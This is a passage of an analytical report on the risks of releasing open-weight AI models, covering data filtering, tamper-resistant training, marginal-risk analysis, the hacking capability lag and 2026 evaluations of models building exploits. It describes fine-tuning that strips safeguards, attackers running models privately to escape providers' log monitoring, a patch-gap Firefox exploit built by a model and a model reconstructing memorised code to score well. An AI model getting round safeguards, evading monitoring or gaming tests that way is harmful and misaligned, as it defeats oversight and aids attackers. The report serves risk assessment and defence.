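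The equivalent for hacking would be to remove programming, one of the main uses of these models. Finding a security flaw means reading code and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend, and programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs. Defenders of a network have to find the same flaws as attackers, and often have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web.

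Developers who filter for hacking therefore remove only the most specialised material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Reflection, the American company behind Beam 1.0, excluded malware source code, collections of known exploits and practical guides to attacking systems from the training data. Reflection also trained the model to refuse hacking requests. Moonshot likewise removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. Such filters can keep a model from learning ready-made attacks, but a capable model might still work out new ones from its knowledge of code. Further training can add to that knowledge, because an agent that practises on software tasks learns from the results of running its own code.

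The effect of these narrow filters is hard to measure. Beam 1.0 scores far below K3.1 Pro on general ability, so a low score on a hacking test might be due to that weakness rather than to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues could isolate the effect of their filter because they also trained matching models without it. Doing this at full scale would roughly double the cost of pre-training, and few companies would want to pay for a second model they don't intend to release.

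### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material and try to make its safeguards hard to undo. Ordinary methods, such as refusal training and "unlearning" (further training meant to erase a subject), fail at this. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently reversed even the best of these methods.

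Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on the model during training. The developer's software fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how much of the unwanted ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this many times, and also trains on ordinary text so that the model stays useful. Henderson and colleagues tried an early version in 2023, and Tamirisa and colleagues developed it for large language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Another method from 2024, by Rosati and colleagues, scrambles the patterns that harmful text produces inside the model, leaving less for an attacker to recover.

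Other researchers tested these methods and found them weaker than they had first seemed. Qi and colleagues showed later in 2024 that a defence could hold against one attack but fail when the attacker chose different training settings. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best hold for only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

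Some of that disagreement may come from the units, because a step usually covers a batch of examples. At 32 per batch, 10,000 examples make only about 310 steps. Even so, several hundred steps is far fewer than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Casper and colleagues consider two explanations possible. Tamper-resistant training may hide knowledge, while filtering prevents it from forming. Each method may also prepare a model for only a few kinds of attack, in which case training against a wider variety, or starting during pre-training, could help.

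Tamper resistance also reduces a model's usefulness more than filtering does. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and the fluency of its writing. Most customers won't notice that a filtered model lacks part of one subject, but they will notice bad writing. A developer competing for users has little reason to accept this damage for protection that lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

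Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that if someone removed a model's refusals, the instructions it gave would not work. But the false belief may not carry over when a user asks in a different way, and changing one belief can disturb others that depend on it.

Combining methods still leaves gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that one kind of unlearning stopped a model from using dangerous documents placed in its prompt, which filtering alone can't do. But that protection did not survive tampering, so an attacker who tampered with the model and had a suitable document could get past both filtering and unlearning.

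### Testing, partial release and tracing

The survey by Casper and colleagues lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Six of them are about making filtering and tamper-resistant training work at full scale, for more kinds of harm, and in models that can search for information they lack.

To find out how dangerous its open model could become, a developer has to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before release and measure the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Without one, a developer can publish high refusal rates for safeguards that fine-tuning would remove in an afternoon.

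Researchers haven't agreed on how to test safeguards properly. Some measure an attacker's effort in steps, others in tokens, computation or money, so results are hard to compare. Most studies use only fine-tuning, although other modifications can also weaken a model's safeguards. Trying every combination is impractical, and nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely skip. Testing the original model also reveals little about the thousands of variants that other people make from it.

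Three problems concern arrangements between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer could release most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody could run the model without the developer's cooperation. The user's machine and the server would then have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also tie the model to particular secure chips, or publish it in an encrypted form that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods for such encryption can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of K3's size. Casper and colleagues treat all three arrangements as steps toward a full release, which ends the protection.

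The last three problems concern tracing models after release. A developer can build a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, into the weights, but it is difficult to make one that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to infer whether one was derived from the other. This could help a developer enforce its licence, or show which release a criminal group's model came from if investigators can get a copy.

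## How much does a new release add to what is already available?

Users can remove most safeguards from a downloaded model, so the danger of a release depends mainly on what the model can do and whether people could already do it some other way. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could cause without it.

### A six-step procedure

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure based on how security specialists analyse threats. One case they worked through was fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent.

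1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that person is, since a lone hacker and a government have different means. In this case, individuals or online groups alter photographs of celebrities or people they know.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one bot on Telegram had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
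3. List the existing defences. Social media companies can remove such images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no special skill can then use the result. There were already several documented cases of harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, but the authorities and websites can act against versions built for this purpose.
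6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models had strong safeguards, people could keep misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models had added considerable risk, but that open models had added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to find flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Their conclusion dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

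The researchers also checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six could still be correct, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the danger. Skipped steps also help explain why the debate had been so heated. One researcher may show that a model writes convincing phishing emails, while another points out that spam filters catch such emails whoever wrote them. Both can be right because they are talking about different steps.

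A developer can't decide whether to publish from this procedure alone, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and covers only harms that someone has already thought of.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into the payroll systems of small firms, and a developer is about to publish a new model.

| What the attackers use | Successful break-ins | Added by the new model |
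|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 20 | 80 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 50 | 50 |
| The previous open-weight model | 90 | 10 |
| The new open-weight model | 100 | |

The right comparison depends on the question. Compared with web search, the model adds 80 break-ins, which is the full effect of giving attackers a capable model without working safeguards. Open release in general adds 50, compared with a world where every capable model stays on its developer's servers. This developer could prevent 10 by withholding its model alone, since the attackers would otherwise use the previous open model.

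The closed models in the example may well be more capable than the new one and lead to fewer break-ins only because filters and bans stop most attackers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such safeguards work. If the filters failed and closed models led to 110 break-ins, the new release would add nothing by that comparison.

The results also depend on defences and the number of attempts. If the firms adopted a login check that stopped half of all attacks, break-ins would fall from 100 to 50 with the new model and from 90 to 45 with the previous one, so the release would add 5 break-ins instead of 10. But an easier tool may attract more attackers. With 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, the new model would lead to 150 break-ins without the login check.

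Small differences between releases are also very hard to measure. Suppose researchers gave two groups of volunteers different models and counted successes. They would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 9% and 10%. If they instead compared a group using web search, with a 2% success rate, to a group using the new model, with a 10% success rate, they would need only about 135 people in each. A developer that compares its model only with the previous release can therefore almost always report that it found no significant increase in risk.

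### Small steps that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose web search alone allowed 20 break-ins, and eight open models then came out one after another, each adding 10 more. A rule that permits any release adding fewer than 15 would have allowed all eight, and break-ins would have risen fivefold, from 20 to 100. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heating water.

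The report proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable, then comparing each release with that fixed limit. If society would accept 60 break-ins, the first four models could be released but not the fifth. Better defences can also keep the total down as models improve. The login check, for instance, would bring the 100 break-ins back under the limit.

The objection applies more to how people use the idea than to the original procedure. In their second step, Kapoor and colleagues ask how much risk there would be without any open models, so an analyst who followed that step would see the whole increase rather than only the increase since the last release. But they also allow comparisons with closed models, which keep improving, so that baseline also rises over time.

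A fixed limit works only if most of the developers who could exceed it agree to respect it, or if governments require them to. If one developer withholds the fifth model and a competitor publishes an equally capable one a month later, the first developer has prevented very little.

### Matching precautions to a model's ability

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues try to combine marginal risk with fixed limits. The contributors work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, so Z.ai helped write rules that would apply to its own models.

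They propose more demanding precautions for models that are closer to the best closed ones:

| Open model compared with the best closed models | Precautions |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About equal | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests and self-regulation by the industry and its users |

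The developer then assigns the model to a zone according to the risk that remains. It can publish the weights of a model in the green zone. In the yellow zone it releases the model in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The paper's example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let vetted security partners try the model, then gave other customers access through the API, and released the weights last.

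Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are released. They also want developers to judge a model by what a well-funded attacker could make it do through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves as released.

The three tiers compare a model with the best closed models, which keep improving. A model that counts as "about equal" one year may therefore count as "well below" the next, although it can do just as much damage. The red zone partly corrects for this because it depends on absolute limits called red lines, such as specified levels of ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that small increases can accumulate, and ask developers to review the overall trend periodically. But the tiers have no numerical boundaries, so it is unclear how far behind a model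 must be to count as "well below".

### The lag in hacking ability

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. One of the most detailed measurements is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which seemed likely to be the best open-weight models for hacking at the time, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well.

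The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen require only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

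At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months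 older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given an estimate of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. For the price of one full run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not when it lacks a necessary skill.

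The study's simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

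In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open models AISI tested matched closed models from before those jumps, so the study could not show how quickly open developers would catch up. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which suggests that the lag has not shrunk since, although Epoch used different tests.

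### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability range from about two months to ten. Epoch AI's latest estimate, published in May 2026, is that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), Hugging Face's autumn report gives a lag of two to five months, based on a composite ranking called AI World. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

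Testers disagree about how far even a single open model trails closed ones. CAISI combined tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on Artificial Analysis's index.

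| Test of GLM-5.2 (released June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of multiple-choice science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% in CAISI's evaluation, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

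One reason is that the public test has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Another is that developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raises this suspicion about Kimi K3 and also thinks that open models often generalise less well than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

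*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark is a product of its era, so it is a mistake to judge all past models by the same ones.

The results also depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If it required the open model to score higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. The best open and closed models differed by an average of 8 points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the best closed models gain about 14 points a year, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

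The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to 195 days by early November, when K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64. A month later it had risen to 93. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a much lower figure than averaging over the year. Raschka also found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

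All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public or testers can access. A company may have had a better model for months before releasing it. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its figure may be too low.

The longer estimates of the lag are probably more useful for judging misuse, because they come from private tests and long simulated attacks, which resemble real work more than exam questions do. On that evidence, the best open models are roughly half a year behind the best closed models when they come out.

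### What keeps the lag short

Developers learn from each other's published methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained them. The following January, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and a paper describing the training method. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's models. After DeepSeek's release, other developers could build on both the method and the weights.

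A developer can sometimes catch up without training a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to more post-training. The improvement took about two months, and Z.ai could skip pretraining, the most expensive part of building a new model.

Distillation is another shortcut. A developer sends a closed model many problems, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. To train an agent, it may collect complete records of the closed model using tools to finish a task. Copying a good solution is much cheaper than having a model find one by trial and error. According to 凤凰网, Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 100,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total, would cost $50,000.

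Closed developers forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, and can close the accounts of those they catch. They also hide much of their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of any open model's ability comes from distillation. Distillation probably shortens the lag behind closed models but can't eliminate it, because a closed model has to exist and be accessible before anyone can copy it. A model trained to imitate answers may also do worse on unfamiliar problems, which could partly explain why open models do worse on private tests.

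Training has also become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and came within two points of GPT-5's score on Epoch's index, apparently with about a tenth of the training computation.

### What could lengthen it

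A shortage of chips is the most obvious threat to open developers. Efficient methods reduce the computation needed to match an old model, but closed developers can use the same methods on far more hardware. Moonshot is already short of chips, and it can't train its next model on the ones it is using to serve customers.

The closed companies could also keep their best models private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few partners, so most competitors could not distil it. If the largest models stay private for longer, open developers will have to rediscover more, and outsiders will find it harder to measure how far behind the open developers are.

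Open developers, too, may hold back dangerous skills, as Moonshot did with hacking in K3.1 Pro. If others do the same, the lag in those skills could grow even while the lag in general ability stays short.

Some evidence, however, suggests that open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a person. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would close the gap in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because open developers learn so much from closed models, which gets harder as the gap narrows.

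### What defenders can do with the interval

The lag gives defenders time to prepare before people can use a new ability without safeguards. Defenders can use the best closed models to search their own software for flaws and fix them before an open model can find the same ones. AISI calls this a short window and points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to get basic security right and use AI in defence.

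Defenders have less time than the full lag between closed and open models, because they have to get access to the closed model, find the flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Many organisations had no access to Mythos Preview, so they depended on software companies that did. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

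People disagree about whether defenders can move fast enough. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, but for different defenders. A large technology company can fix its own servers within days, while a hospital may have equipment it can't update without the manufacturer's help.

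A developer can give defenders more time by sharing an open model with them before publishing it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A few weeks of early access is short compared with the lag between closed and open models, but it lets defenders test their systems against the exact model that attackers will later have. It also helps defenders who could never get into the closed companies' early-access programmes.

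Some defences take longer than half a year to put in place. For example, Tse and colleagues suggest making biological attacks harder by requiring companies that make DNA to check what customers order. A legislature would have to pass the law, and the companies would have to build and test their checks. If governments wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability in biology, an open model may well match it before the law takes effect.

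## Does open release help attackers break into computers?

By autumn 2026 the best open-weight models could build working attacks on widely used software with almost no human help. It is much harder to find out how many attackers use them, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, so open release can also make computers safer if defenders act quickly enough.

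### What a model does in an attack

Many break-ins start with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its author didn't intend. Specialists find these mistakes by reading code, or by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes. A model reads code much faster than a person, and an attacker with enough GPUs can run many copies at once.

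A crash doesn't give the attacker much. To read files or run commands, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Writing one can take an expert weeks. Browsers also confine their riskiest parts in a "sandbox", so an attacker often has to combine several flaws to get out. A model can write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again for hours.

Once inside one machine, the attacker looks for passwords and poorly protected systems that give access to others. An AI agent does this in much the same way as ordinary programming, by typing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The hard part is keeping track of a long plan and recovering when a step fails.

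Many criminals never need an exploit, because they can trick an employee into revealing a password. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta before co-founding a security company, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task is the bottleneck in most computer crime. On that view, a model that helps a little with every stage, including the fraudulent conversations, could matter more than one that excels at finding software flaws. Most published tests measure technical skills, so they provide little evidence about how much models help with fraud.

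### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together and published the results four days before Moonshot released the weights. One test was ExploitBench, the public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI had earlier used in part on GLM-5.2. The full version has 41 tasks. A model earns credit for each milestone on the way to a full exploit:

1. reaching the faulty code and making the program crash;
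2. reading and writing memory that should be off limits;
3. taking control of what the program does next;
4. running any code the attacker chooses, which is enough to hijack the target.

K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3 could help an attacker partway with many flaws, but someone with real expertise would still have had to do the rest.

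K3 did better at moving through "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can fail and try again. If that rate held, ten separate attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. But a single success is weak evidence for the rate. A real company, unlike the simulated one, might also notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness.

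The American models ran with their filters off, as they did in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2, and criminals don't get those versions. K3's safeguards never stopped the testers from attempting an attack, so the practical advantage of a closed model for criminals was smaller than the gap in scores.

### GLM-5.3, a month later

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later. CAISI assessed it on September 17 and found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's evaluation, in which GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance. The simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

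Anthropic sells competing closed models and had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, so it had an interest in finding that an open model was as capable as Mythos Preview and poorly protected. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself gave the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That is far above K3's 32%, though Z.ai may have run the benchmark differently.

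The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks using 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each with several stages that depend on one another. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model used its access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

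Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In another test, the researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. That doesn't work for a flaw already in the original, so such tests may overstate how well a model finds new flaws. Irregular has seen closed models reconstruct code from memory too.

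### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Epoch AI's test on Firefox largely avoids the problem of memorised answers, because it used versions released after GLM-5.3. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code for a security fix before it ships the new version to users. During this "patch gap", attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Mozilla tries to make this harder by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements.

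*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured how much protection this offers. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public up to that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. The model then worked alone to recognise which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use and combine them into an attack.

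The result was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. An attacker could also steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The attack worked on all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

Each version was current for about a week on average. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, reports that GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours to build an attack. An attacker would therefore often have had several days to use it before the next version came out. Every attack also relied on an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. Epoch told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27.

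The same approach failed on Chrome, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on it. Stronger software protections evidently still make a large difference, at least against this model. Epoch advises developers to ship fixes to users sooner after publishing them, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

An attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the page, stay off the browser makers' lists of dangerous sites, and turn the stolen files into money or intelligence. An experienced gang already knows how to do this, and GLM-5.3 could save it the cost of hiring an exploit developer. A beginner with $1,000 would get the exploit but might not know how to carry out the other steps.

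### Saxe's argument about monitoring

Saxe, writing about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, was less concerned with what the model could do than with who could watch people use it. Attackers could already get help from closed models by setting up fake accounts and disguising their requests, but the companies kept logs. A company that later discovered the abuse could read the attackers' methods, goals and targets in its logs and warn the victims. Saxe thinks this risk had discouraged many attackers from relying on AI agents.

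Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed the risk because attackers could train away its refusals and run it on eight GPUs in a warehouse. Saxe also expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. That would make privacy cheaper for attackers who need only one or two agents, but it would also create new logs that police could read if they seized the seller's servers.

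There is some evidence that monitoring works. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on customers who used its models to break into organisations, one of them in an espionage campaign. Anthropic could describe these operations in detail because they had passed through its systems. But logging did not deter these attackers. Nobody has measured how many others stayed away from closed models for fear of exposure, and Saxe says only that this risk "seems" to have limited attackers.

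Saxe did not conclude that Z.ai should have withheld the model. Saxe argued that criminals would get capable agents regardless, so defenders needed the strongest tools, including Mythos, as soon as possible, even if some attackers also got access to Mythos. Saxe's company works in security and could benefit from spending on defensive tools, but the point about logs doesn't depend on that.

### Lambert's reply to the warnings

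Nathan Lambert, who made the hardware cost argument in April, returned to the subject in October with *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month. Lambert considered it as capable as Mythos and saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that if someone had leaked Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

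A few weeks later, a rush of announcements revealed critical flaws in popular software, including the programming platform GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim and mostly stood by it, but admitted to being nervous and not an expert on hacking. "Fine" now seemed the wrong word to Lambert, who expected an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software.

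The events of Black October do not show what GLM-5.3 contributed. When a flaw is announced, somebody has found and reported it, which is usually the first step towards fixing it. A surge in announcements could come from defenders searching with new models, from attackers doing the same, or from both. Lambert also mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of that month, but points out that such exchanges were losing money to hackers long before AI could help.

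The lack of publicly attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminals' hands. An open model with similar skills had been available for two months by the end of October, and nothing on that scale had happened. Public evidence of smaller harms is much weaker, as Saxe's argument implies. The developer of a closed model can identify criminals who use it and publish a report, but when criminals run GLM-5.3 themselves, investigators who see the break-in usually can't tell which model helped, or whether any did. Victims may also take much longer than a month or two to discover a careful intruder.

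Lambert and Saxe disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both expect more attacks and think the remedy is to strengthen defences quickly. They differ mainly on how much damage will happen in the meantime, and neither has the data to settle this.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had stolen passwords and other data from an Asian government it did not name. Taiwan confirmed a day later that it had been the target, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Taiwan's statement did not mention China. Officials said they had fully investigated the attack and that the affected agencies had dealt with it.

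Dream had found an archive of about 1,400 items from the attackers' working files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the attack came in 12 waves over roughly four days in early July. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, each on its own target or technique. They mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Experts suspect an operator based in China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. The operation later reached the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and some of the government's IT suppliers, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

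Tenable explains that the attack's operator built the system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added software to coordinate them. These programs are harnesses, which a user can connect to an open-weight model or, through an API, to a closed one. Headlines that called the attack open source could therefore be misread as saying that it used an open-weight model. TechRadar reported that the attackers used "eight open-source AI models", apparently confusing models with the eight parallel agents.

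The attack therefore doesn't show that open weights helped anyone. Investigators would have to say which model the agents ran on to establish that. The agents could not have used downloaded copies of K3 or GLM-5.3, because those weights were not yet public in early July, but the dates don't rule out GLM-5.2. The attack does weaken one of Lambert's points from April, that attackers would lack a good enough harness, because this operator assembled one largely from free parts.

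Calling the attack "fully autonomous" is also an exaggeration, because a person built the system and chose the victim before the agents decided how to proceed. Dream sells AI-based defences, so it has a reason to stress how new the attack was. Taiwan's confirmation and the recovered files are good evidence that the attack took place, but we can't tell from them how much longer human hackers would have needed.

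### Defending with open models

Z.ai's main argument for publishing GLM-5.3 was that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai contrasted this with the restricted access to Mythos. Anthropic's selected partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This was a large benefit, but Anthropic and its partners directed it, whereas anyone can use GLM-5.3 to check their own code. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

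Before the release, Z.ai and a group of Chinese universities and security companies used GLM-5.3 to search real software for flaws. They found 2,436 flaws and rated 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, across 269 projects in total, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The flaws affected operating systems, browsers and network software, and some were about 40 years old.

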